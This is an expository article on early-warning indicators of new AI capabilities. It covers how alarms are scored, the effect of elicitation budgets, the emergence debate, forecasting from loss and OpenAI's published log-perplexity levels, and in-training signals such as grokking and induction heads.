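# Early-warning indicators of new capabilities in AI systems

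## What counts as an early warning

An early-warning indicator of a new AI capability is a measurement that changes before a system gains the capability, or before people generally know the system has it. Researchers take these measurements from a system's training, from tests, and from records of how people use it. Economists have applied the same idea to currency crises. In *Leading indicators of currency crises*, Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart proposed monitoring exports, exchange rates and similar series, and treating an unusual value as a signal that a crisis may follow within 24 months. Edison's *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* built on their method and found that it anticipated some of the crises of 1997 and 1998 fairly well, though it had several weaknesses.

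AI developers want early warning because careful testing and safeguards take time. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, closely assessing a model that may be near a dangerous level of ability takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if the first results look worrying. Several developers have also published capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they say a model needs stronger safeguards. A developer who finds out only after a model has crossed a threshold has no time left to prepare those safeguards.

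### Capabilities, events and alarms

A capability is something an AI system can do when someone sets it up and prompts it well, whether or not anyone has seen it do so. Scoring a warning also requires a date, which this definition doesn't give. The date used is that of the event, defined as the first time a system passes a stated test for the capability.

Intrusion into computer networks is one example. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, runs a simulated network called The Last Ones. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) scores progress through it in 32 steps. A model completing all 32 steps is a definite event, whereas people could argue for years about whether "AI can break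 into companies."

An indicator raises an alarm when it crosses a level fixed beforehand. The lead time is the time from the alarm to the event. A miss is an event with no alarm before it, and a false alarm is an alarm with no event after it within a stated period. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, a preprint on very small language models, adds two useful rules: an alarm after the event earns no credit, and the test for the event must use an absolute score, never a fraction of the best score the same model eventually reaches. Howe adopted the second rule after the fractional version failed twice, once because of a single stray value late in training.

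Whether an alarm is an error or an unusually good warning can depend on the period the evaluator stated in advance. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a monitor for models that start to behave badly in general after training on a narrow set of bad examples. Across 468 saved copies of models in training, the monitor raised five alarms that counted as false. All five came from training runs that later crossed the danger line, so they would have counted as correct warnings if the stated period had been long enough.

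An indicator is leading if it moves before the event, coincident if it moves with the event and lagging if it moves afterwards. The same monitor was mostly coincident. In the 24 runs where both the alarm and the real crossing had a date, the alarm came early in 4, at the same training step in 16 and late in 4. The median lead time was therefore zero, so the monitor detected crossings fairly well but gave almost no warning of them. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for software that watches a model's answer as the model writes it. The software can warn before a failure begins, detect the failure while it is under way, or classify the finished answer, and only a warning leaves time to prevent the failure altogether.

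These labels describe an indicator relative to a particular event, so one measurement can have two of them. A rise in the number of people using AI for some task lags the capability itself, since people cannot use an ability that no system has. The same rise may still lead wider public awareness of the capability.

### Elicitation

Elicitation is the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and computing budget that testers use to bring out what a model can do. Much of it happens in the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which better elicitation improved results as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. Budget alone can determine whether a model succeeds. AISI found that no model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, the word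 fragments in which language models read and write. When testers raised one recent model's budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, the cyber tasks it could complete 80% of the time went from those that take an expert around 40 minutes to those that take around 4 hours. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, concludes that a capability claim that doesn't specify the elicitation used is a claim about a test configuration.

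A laboratory that tests with a small budget records a new capability late, so an alarm that seems to have come months early may have followed the capability. Abilities can also emerge without a new model. The Frontier Model Forum notes that abilities out of reach at a model's launch may come within reach months later, as users find better prompts and tools. McFadyen and colleagues compared successive models from Anthropic and OpenAI and found that newer ones usually reached higher scores at large budgets, so a fixed small budget can hide more of a model's ability with each generation.

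### The records behind the indicators

The earliest indicators are measurements taken during training. The most common is log-perplexity, a model's average error in predicting the next piece of a text it has not seen before. Developers can track it throughout training, even when the model is not yet capable enough for ordinary tests.

Benchmark scores are results on a fixed set of questions or tasks, which makes them easy to compare across models. Once leading models' scores bunch together at the high end, the benchmark is saturated and can no longer show that one model is better than another. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, gives the example of MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. GPT-3 scored about 43% when the test appeared in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4%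 by 2023, and many leading models have since scored in the high 80s.

Testers can also measure a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate. A task's length is the estimated time skilled people need for it. AISI interprets one such result to mean that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in the test.

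Deployment logs record what people ask AI systems to do in real use, and what the systems do in response. The logs begin only when people start using a model, so any warning they give about that model comes late. But the Frontier Model Forum suggests that watching earlier models in use can help developers assess the next one.

An occupational skill measure, by contrast, rates the skills, abilities or tasks that a job requires of the people who do it. O*NET, a United States database of occupations, is an example. An improvement in a model does not by itself change these ratings, because they describe work. People confuse them with measures of AI capability partly because the two share words, such as "programming", which can name a line in a job profile or a category of AI test, and partly because AI results are often described in terms of human career levels. AISI reports that models began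 to complete expert-level cyber tasks in 2025, up from apprentice-level tasks in 2023. Expert-level tasks are those that typically call for ten or more years of experience. The years of experience indicate how difficult the tasks are, but completing them does not show that a model could hold the expert's job, which includes much that the test left out.

### Named capabilities and general change

Some indicators help predict whether the next model will have a specific capability, such as completing a particular kind of intrusion. One example is the number of steps that current models finish on The Last Ones, a 32-step intrusion test, because that number can rise from model to model before any model finishes the whole test. The Frontier Model Forum says developers are experimenting with this kind of partial credit in the hope of getting earlier signals.

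Other indicators track whether progress in general is speeding up. These include capability indices, which combine a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number, and doubling times within a single field. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, but cautioned that the fitted curve was neither a prediction nor a law. Elicitation affects the measured pace of progress as well as the measured level of capability. For models of the past year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million.

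People also watch the inputs to AI, such as computing power and investment. Sarma and colleagues rate the growth of computing power as a robust signal, though they add that compute is necessary but not sufficient for capability. Growth in compute gives little indication of which ability will arrive next.

The two types of indicator call for different responses. A warning sign specific to computer intrusion helps a developer decide which safeguards to prepare, but provides no information about biological capabilities. A jump in a general index is a reason to test sooner and more widely, but does not identify which capabilities to test. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that nobody can yet reliably predict how much a given benchmark gain will improve real-world ability.

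Neither sort of indicator warns of a capability that nobody has thought to test. An indicator for a named capability covers only that capability. A general index combines existing tests, so an ability outside them may not change its value. The Frontier Model Forum gives computer use as an example of a qualitatively new ability that may need separate assessment, even when the model looks weaker on traditional benchmarks. Scoring an indicator also requires a stated test, so an indicator can have a perfect record even if it gave no warning of an important new capability.

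### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose an evaluator follows one indicator over 40 periods. In 8 of them, a model passes one of the stated tests for the first time. The indicator raises an alarm before 6 of these 8 events, and also in 4 of the other 32 periods.

| | Event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 6 hits | 4 false alarms | 10 |
| No alarm | 2 misses | 28 correct silences | 30 |
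| Total | 8 | 32 | 40 |

The hit rate is the share of events that had a warning. Newcastle University's *Contingency Table*, a page on flood forecasts, defines it as hits divided by hits plus misses, which here is 6/8, or 75%. The false-alarm rate is the share of quiet periods that had an alarm, which is 4/32, or 12.5%. Someone who has just received an alarm wants a third figure, the share of alarms that are true, which is 6/10, or 60%.

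The remaining 4 of 10 make up the false-alarm ratio, which is easy to confuse with the false-alarm rate. The Developmental Testbed Center's *Verification Statistics for Binary Categorical Forecasts*, a guide for meteorologists, distinguishes the two, but *Hazards Assessment Verification for Heavy Precipitation* (2008), an official page on rain forecasts, calls the ratio the "false alarm rate". In the example, a reader who confused them would be off by a factor of more than three.

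The gap widens as events become rarer. With the same 8 events and the same two rates but 320 quiet periods, the indicator raises 40 false alarms along with its 6 hits, so only about 13% of its alarms are true. Overall accuracy does not show this problem. In the original table, the indicator is right in 34 of 40 periods, or 85%, but a rule that never raises an alarm is right in 80%. The Developmental Testbed Center describes an 1884 tornado study in which Finley reported 96.6% accuracy. His peers pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%.

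The 75% hit rate is also uncertain because it comes from only 8 events. Its 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method) runs from about 41% to 93%, so the indicator could be excellent or mediocre. An evaluator can usually raise the hit rate by lowering the alarm threshold, but this also produces more false alarms. Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart set their thresholds to balance false signals against missed crises. For dangerous capabilities, the Frontier Model Forum reports that developers may lean towards testing too many models, because missing a capability is worse than running an unnecessary test.

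### Perfect ranking without warning

Researchers often judge an indicator by how well it ranks cases, but ranking does not measure lead time. Suppose that five models gain an ability on days 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 of their training, and that an indicator jumps for each model on the day it gains the ability. The indicator ranks the five models perfectly but gives no advance warning.

Howe trained 30 small models that differed only in their random seeds, and recorded when each one learned to copy repeated sequences. Two indicators predicted the order in which the models learned this equally well, with a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 means perfect order. The first tracked the formation of an internal component that the ability depends on, and gave a median warning of 975 training steps, about 15% of the training run. The second used the model's prediction error on its training text. Its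 median warning was only 50 steps, and in at least one model it came after the ability had appeared, so Howe calls it "a nowcast, not a forecast". He had planned to compare the two by rank correlation alone, and he reports that this was a mistake. The models had two layers and learned an artificial language, so the 975-step lead is weak evidence about large systems, but rank correlation does not measure lead time in models of any size.

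De Negri and colleagues found a starker case in three ordinary language models, whose answers sometimes fall into a loop and repeat until they hit the length limit. A rule that checked only whether an answer had reached the limit scored almost perfectly on AUROC, a common measure for monitors that gives the probability that a failing answer gets a higher rating than a healthy one. But the rule could fire only after the loop had used up all the available space.

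## Predicting a capability from smaller or weaker models

A developer about to train a large new model usually has smaller or older ones to test, and a warning from those would come early and take little extra work. Whether they can provide one depends on how abilities grow with scale. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and argued that nobody can predict such an ability simply by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. In one of the paper's examples, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Scores then rose steeply, with almost no warning in the smaller models' results.

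### The dispute over emergence

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jump often comes from the scoring. They found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, appeared under just two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match with the correct answer, and the other only when the model rates the correct option highest. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, performance improved smoothly with model size.

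Suppose an answer takes 10 steps, and a model gets each step right with the same probability, independently of the others. The probability of a fully correct answer is then the per-step probability raised to the tenth power.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all 10 right |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

If an answer requires ten correct steps, raising the success rate on each step from 50% to 80% brings the share of fully correct answers to only 11%. Raising it from 80% to 95% brings that share to 60%. Scores for whole answers therefore stay nearly flat for a long stretch and then jump, but a tester who records individual steps sees steady progress and can calculate in advance that half the answers will be right once each step succeeds about 93% of the time.

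The calculation is only as accurate as its assumption that the steps are independent. If a model always completes nine steps and never the tenth, it gets 90% of its steps right, so the formula predicts that it will finish the task 35% of the time, but it never does. Partial credit on long tasks such as The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step intrusion test, has the same problem. If one late step needs a skill that the model lacks, progress on the earlier steps is a poor guide to when it will finish the task. Conversely, an agent that notices and repairs its own mistakes can do better than the formula predicts.

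One objection to the whole argument is that many of the abilities people worry about are all-or-nothing in use. An intruder who gets through 31 of 32 steps has not reached the target, and a proof with one false step doesn't prove the theorem. A jump in the whole-task score is then a real jump in what the model can accomplish, even if the underlying skills improved smoothly. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps under a binary score but rises continuously under a finer one. For early warning, the label matters less than whether testers can find the finer score before the jump and know what value to watch for.

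Wei and colleagues had already run into the second difficulty when they saw that models' prediction error on the correct answers fell at sizes where accuracy was still no better than chance. This did not tell them at what size accuracy would start to rise. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergence as contested, and notes that underlying measures such as prediction error follow a smooth power law across scales. The smooth curve is useful, but a forecaster also has to know where on it the ability appears.

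Some jumps in capability may be real rather than an effect of how the test is scored. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) studies a retrieval problem that a transformer, the usual design for language models, can solve at a given difficulty only if it has enough layers. A model with too few layers has no weak version of the ability that a more sensitive test could detect. This is a good counterexample to the claim that every jump is an illusion, but the problem is artificial, and a model that can write down intermediate results may need fewer layers. The result also doesn't show how many of the jumps in large models have this cause.

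### Finding a signal below the jump

Some of the flatness before a jump comes from tests that are too coarse. If a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 tries and is given 100 such problems with one try each, it has about a 90% chance of scoring zero, the same score as a model that can never solve them.

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measures success rates for models that an ordinary test would score at zero. The researchers sampled answers from a model until it produced correct ones, then divided the number of successes by the number of tries. They fitted a curve to the success rates of small models and extended it to a larger one. The curve's shape comes from multiplying the chances of getting each step of an answer right. If prediction error falls as a power of model size N, the chance of a fully correct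 answer grows roughly as exp(−cN^−α), where c and α are constants fitted for each task. Before training a 2.4-billion-parameter model, the researchers predicted its performance on code generation to within 0.05%.

The method works best where a computer can check answers quickly and a lucky guess is unlikely, as with short programs. On a four-option test, guessing alone gives 25%, which hides a rare real success. The time and computation required are a more serious obstacle for the abilities that developers most want to foresee. Measuring a success rate of one in 100,000 takes on the order of 100,000 attempts, which is feasible for a ten-line program but not for a computer intrusion that runs for hours. Hu and colleagues also found a task on which performance grew faster than their standard curve allowed. Extrapolating from small models would have predicted that this ability would appear later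 than it did.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues found in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) that fine-tuning, which is extra training on examples of a particular task, brings out an ability in weaker models than would otherwise show it. The jump in performance came earlier when they used more examples. They fine-tuned small models on varying amounts of data, fitted a curve to how the jump moved, and extended the curve to zero examples to estimate when a model without fine-tuning would gain the ability. On four established benchmarks, including MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems, they could in some cases tell whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability.

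That "up to four times" implies a rough lead time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the training compute of leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that pace, predicting a capability at four times the compute gives ten months to a year of warning, minus the time the experiment takes. That would be useful, but the method reached that far only in some cases, and the researchers already knew that larger models had the abilities they were predicting. Using the method on a new danger also requires a good set of training examples for it.

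Both methods require running experiments on a chain of related models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto avoided this in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) by using published results from about 100 existing models. They reduced each model's scores on standard benchmarks to a few underlying numbers, and found that within a family of models these numbers rise steadily with the logarithm of training compute. Families differ in how much ability they get from the same compute, which is why a plot of scores against raw compute looks scattered. They then fitted an S-shaped curve relating these numbers to scores on a harder task. Several supposedly emergent abilities followed such curves, and the researchers could predict GPT-4's performance as an agent (a model that acts through tools over many steps) from simpler tests and weaker models.

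Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), who build a capability index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, note that forecasting from an S-shaped curve is especially hard while every model is still on its flat lower part. They also suspect that their method overrates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. If so, a forecaster who relied on those ratings would probably predict the capability too late.

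In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues made forecasts specific enough to check. They compared six forecasting methods on 38 past models and chose one with two stages. This method first predicts a future model's Elo rating (a score based on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers) from its release date, then predicts its benchmark score from that rating. They forecast that by the beginning of 2026 agents would solve 54% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, with little elicitation, and 87% with the best elicitation available.

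In November 2025 Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, which was about the best published result at the turn of the year, so the forecast for the best agents was about six points too high. The forecast for little elicitation was about 20 points too low. The same model solved about 74% on the benchmark's own leaderboard for a deliberately plain harness. The forecasters used a different harness, so the comparison is rough, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might be too conservative because it ignored the gains from letting models compute for longer while answering. For anyone using forecasts as a warning, forecasting too low is the worse error, because ordinary users could do more, and sooner, than the forecast implied.

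Even so, this forecast was comparatively easy. Agents already solved more than half of the benchmark when the forecast appeared, so the curve was steep by then. Forecasting the first success on a task that no model can do is harder, and there is less evidence about how well such forecasts work.

### Training loss as the predictor

Another approach is to measure how well a model predicts text, rather than its size or compute. The first stage of building a language model is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The result is a base model. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains how to score a base model by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that came next, then averaging the results. This average is the log-perplexity, which researchers also call the loss. A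 model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would score 0.69, and one that gave 25% would score 1.39.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models of different sizes, up to 32 billion parameters, on different amounts of text, keeping the kind of text and the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) the same. Models with the same loss performed about equally well on 12 sets of test questions, whatever their size. On some of the tests, including MMLU, models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a threshold of about 2.2, and improved after that. Switching to a smoother scoring rule did not remove the threshold, which counts against the view that scoring creates all the jumps.

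This suggests forecasting in two stages, from compute to loss and then from loss to ability. The first stage can work very well. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes predicting GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's internal code from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute, and its success rate on a selection of programming problems from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. But the report also describes a test on which larger models had done steadily worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend, and the loss did not indicate that this would happen.

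The second stage is the difficult one. Du and colleagues could locate a loss threshold because some of their models had crossed it. Once one developer has found such a threshold, others whose models are still above it may be able to use it as a warning, if they measure loss in the same way. But a developer whose model reaches a lower loss than any previous model has no earlier crossing to learn from.

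### The levels that OpenAI published

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the largest public attempt so far to link loss to abilities. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the log-perplexity of the company's base models since GPT-3.5 on held-out code from its codebase, and proposes the measure as a basis for shared limits on development. The table adds the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that a model at each level of log-perplexity gives to the correct next token.

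| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI associates with the level |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | New abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | A run of groundbreaking mathematical results |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | "Further transformative capabilities", not specified |

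These numbers are not comparable with the threshold of 2.2 that Du and colleagues found, since both the text and the tokenizer differ.

OpenAI reports that it had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year to evaluate them. When it upgraded to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, the model began to resolve, one after another, questions that its staff had long thought about. Because OpenAI had started posing open problems well before the upgrade, this is better evidence of a sudden change than a comparison between models that faced different tests. It is weaker evidence that the log-perplexity caused the change. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, accepts that the two went together but asks how much of the correlation arises because everything about the models keeps improving over time. A fair test would compare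 base models with different log-perplexities after giving them the same later training, harness and budget, but OpenAI's post doesn't report one.

The table has a more basic weakness as a record of early warning, because OpenAI matched the levels to the abilities after the abilities had appeared. OpenAI acknowledges that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at those levels. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, is quoted by thezvi as remarking that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would fall where on the scale. OpenAI did publish the window from 0.68 to 0.70 in advance, but Pachocki writes that he doesn't know what will appear there and that testers may not be looking for it today. Without a named ability and a test for it, almost any impressive result in that window could count as a success, and it would be hard to say what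 would count as a false alarm.

The series also includes a long period in which abilities changed but log-perplexity hardly did. thezvi points out that OpenAI's base models improved little on this measure between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. In that time, OpenAI's models learned to reason at length before answering, and the models that AISI tested, from several developers, reached expert-level cyber tasks. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also have similar log-perplexities, although GPT-5.5 is a much later model.

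Pachocki answers that pretraining creates latent abilities and later techniques bring them out. On this view, GPT-4 already had the makings of a reasoning model in 2023. OpenAI acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing, greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. Pachocki may well be right, but if the abilities were latent for two or three years, a developer watching for a fall in loss would have had no warning of when somebody would find the technique to elicit them.

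Part of the flat stretch could be a measurement error. thezvi reports a concern that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Log-perplexity is an average per token, so it depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. If a model's total prediction error on a file of 1,000 tokens is 900, its score is 0.90. If a new tokenizer splits the same file into 900 longer tokens and the total error stays the same, the score rises to 1.00, even though the model predicts the file as well as before. Without a correction, such a change would hide real progress. According to thezvi, the researcher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the whole graph is an artefact. thezvi doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of held-out data.

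Averaging causes another problem, which better data would not fix. If one token in a 1,000-token file requires a difficult insight, a model that raises its probability for that token from 1% to 90% has learned something important, yet its log-perplexity on the file drops by only about 0.0045. The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was about 0.08. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) cites experiments in which models kept a low perplexity on long documents even when they failed to retrieve information from the middle or had no access to the information they needed. So a small change in log-perplexity can accompany a large change in a specific ability, and low perplexity doesn't guarantee that an ability is present.

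### When the next level might arrive

Log-perplexity is at least a number that forecasters can extrapolate. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

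The forecast depends heavily on the choice of line. At the recent rate, models would go from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months and reach 0.68 in about six. At the older rate, those drops would take about 2.7 and 3.6 years. The steep line is based on less than a year of models, so anyone using it needs to know why the fall sped up and whether the cause will last.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the discussion site LessWrong, offers a mundane explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and then solved the problem, applied the research that had accumulated in the meantime and used computing power that it had not been able to exploit before. gw notes that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw presents this as the explanation that others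 have to beat, without claiming that it is certainly right. It fits OpenAI's own statement that the acceleration came mostly from long-term investments in research and compute, and only in smaller part from automation.

If gw is right, much of the drop in 2026 came from clearing a backlog, and the pace should ease once OpenAI has used it up. Pachocki thinks it could quicken instead, because AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's most recent models. He thinks pretraining research could conceivably see, as soon as 2027, the kind of avalanche that mathematics has just had. A few months of data isn't enough to tell which is more likely. Log-perplexity also has a floor, because no model can predict a body of code perfectly, and OpenAI doesn't know where that floor is. It expects progress to slow near the floor while each small gain brings a larger leap in ability, so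 equal drops in log-perplexity may not mean equal gains in ability.

A second developer has now made a better test possible. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft announced, in a statement that thezvi reproduces, that the company's MAI-2 Base model scores 0.819 on OpenAI's held-out code, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Microsoft uses the same tokenizer, so the two scores are comparable. If log-perplexity predicts ability across developers, Microsoft's model should match GPT-5.6 Sol in mathematics and cybersecurity after comparable post-training, and a Microsoft model that reaches 0.76 should begin to solve open problems like those OpenAI describes. To test the second prediction, Microsoft could record the problems and the log-perplexity level before it trains that model.

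## Signals inside a single training run

Extrapolating from smaller models requires several finished models to compare. A developer can also study a single model as it trains by saving copies, called checkpoints, and examining each one. Sometimes a model's internal structure changes before its answers improve, so measuring that structure could give early warning of a new ability. Researchers understand this best in two cases, grokking and induction heads.

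### Grokking

In grokking, a network memorises its training examples early but only starts to get new examples right much later. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) reported this in networks trained on small, artificial sets of calculations, where accuracy on unseen examples could rise from chance to perfect.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens inside a network between fitting its training data and generalising. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. The training set contained 30% of the possible pairs of numbers. The network soon answered all of these correctly, but it generalised to the rest only after around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

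The researchers examined the trained network's internals and found the method it had learned. It turns each number into a rotation around a circle, combines the two rotations and computes the answer from the result, using five frequencies. Removing those frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies improved it slightly.

This analysis provided two measures to apply to earlier checkpoints. Restricted loss is the network's prediction error when only the five key frequencies remain in its output, so it falls as the rotation method begins to work. Excluded loss is the error on the training examples when those five frequencies are removed. Memorised answers barely depend on any particular frequency, so a rise in excluded loss means the network is starting to rely on the rotation method.

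| Epochs | Ordinary error | Progress measures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Training error falls, test error stays high | Excluded loss falls, restricted loss stays high |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Both stay flat | Excluded loss rises, restricted loss starts to fall |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Test error suddenly drops | Excluded loss levels off, restricted loss keeps falling |

The internal change began about 8,000 epochs before the test error dropped. The drop came late because the network held its memorised answers alongside the general method. Weight decay, a training penalty on large parameters, eventually removed the memorised answers.

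Those 8,000 epochs do not count as lead time, because the researchers learned which frequencies to track only by studying the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on AI models' internals, notes that progress measures are typically found this way. Knowing the frequencies in advance would not be enough either. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general way to predict when the jump will come, and that their measures apply only to small networks on this one task. A usable warning needs a component that forms before the ability and that researchers can recognise in a run they have never seen.

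### Induction heads

Language models have such a component for the ability to copy a pattern from earlier in a text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two attention heads, components that pass information between tokens, together produce this ability. Suppose a text mentions "Captain Okafor" and later repeats the word "Captain". The first head, called a previous-token head, has added to each word a record of the word before it, so "Okafor" carries the information that it followed "Captain". The second, called an induction head, uses this record to locate "Okafor" and raises its probability as the next word. The induction head needs the output of an earlier layer, so an ordinary transformer with only one layer cannot form the pair.

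Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers and found that induction heads formed within a narrow window early in training. In the larger models, this window was between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, or 1% to 2% of the way through training. Most of the models' in-context learning, meaning their improvement in prediction as they get more preceding text, appeared abruptly in the same window. In small models, switching off the induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning, so the link there is causal. For large models, the evidence is mostly correlational. Training loss shows a small bump during the change, which is too late to serve as a warning.

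Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, found that previous-token heads formed in one stage of training and induction heads in the next in a two-layer model with about 3 million parameters. They identified the stages with the local learning coefficient, a number that is lower when there are more ways to change a model's parameters slightly without affecting its loss. Plateaus in this number mark the boundaries between stages, and most stages coincided with recognisable changes in structure or behaviour. But observers can confidently identify a plateau only after it has ended, and they cannot tell from it which ability is coming. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) traced the same circuit with other measurements, called susceptibilities, again in a model whose development researchers already knew.

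Before training starts, a developer can forecast when induction heads will form. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) found that they form after about 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62) updates, where B is the number of text sequences in each update and C is their length in tokens. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, that gives about 2,800 updates. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed times in models of 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. No signal from inside a run can give such early warning. However, the researchers fitted the formula to runs in which the heads had already formed, so it can't forecast an ability that no model has yet shown. It also predicts the same number of updates for every run with the same B and C.

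### A separate forecast for each run

Howe tried to predict the differences that this formula leaves out, using his 30 models with identical settings. The alarm went off when a previous-token head in the first layer first reached a score of 0.10. The event occurred when a model predicted the repeat of a random sequence better than its first appearance by at least 2 nats, or roughly seven times the probability, in two consecutive checks. This measure is continuous, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create the jump.

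The alarm came 825 to 1,125 steps before the event in all 30 runs. The rule based on training loss had a median lead of only 50 steps, even though Howe chose its threshold in hindsight to favor it.

All 30 events fell between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so a forecaster who ignored the alarm and always guessed the middle of that range would have been off by at most 875 steps. The alarm allowed a much narrower forecast. Howe used 15 of the runs to set a window about 300 steps wide, and the event fell inside it in all the other 15.

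He then tested the rule, unchanged, on new runs. The event fell within the window in all 10 runs with a wider model and less repetition in the text, and in 9 of 10 runs with a new artificial language. But the rule failed when the speed of learning changed. Halving the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, made the gap between alarm and event 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long.

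Across 80 runs, the alarm came at a median of 84% of the way from the start of training to the event. Howe therefore replaced the fixed number of steps with a multiple of the alarm's step, predicting the event at 1.19 times that step, within a window from 1.11 to 1.36 times. The new rule passed a blind test at a new learning rate in all 5 runs.

The new rule covers more situations but is less precise. If the alarm comes at step 5,000, the best estimate for the event is step 5,950, and the window runs from 5,550 to 6,800. That window is 1,250 steps wide, longer than the expected wait of 950 steps.

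The rule's warning also comes late, after about 84% of the time to the event has passed. In the large models that Olsson and colleagues studied, induction heads formed in the first 1% to 2% of training. If the same fraction applied to those models, a 100-day run would give only about four to eight hours of warning. Howe does not know why the fraction is 84%, or whether it would be the same for other abilities.

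### Runs in which the capability cannot form

Measuring an alarm's false-positive rate requires runs that never gain the ability. Howe therefore built 15 runs in which the ability cannot form, which he calls manufactured negatives. For 10, he removed all repetition from the training text, so that learning to copy would not help the model. The other 5 used single-layer models. The alarm did not go off in any of the 15 runs.

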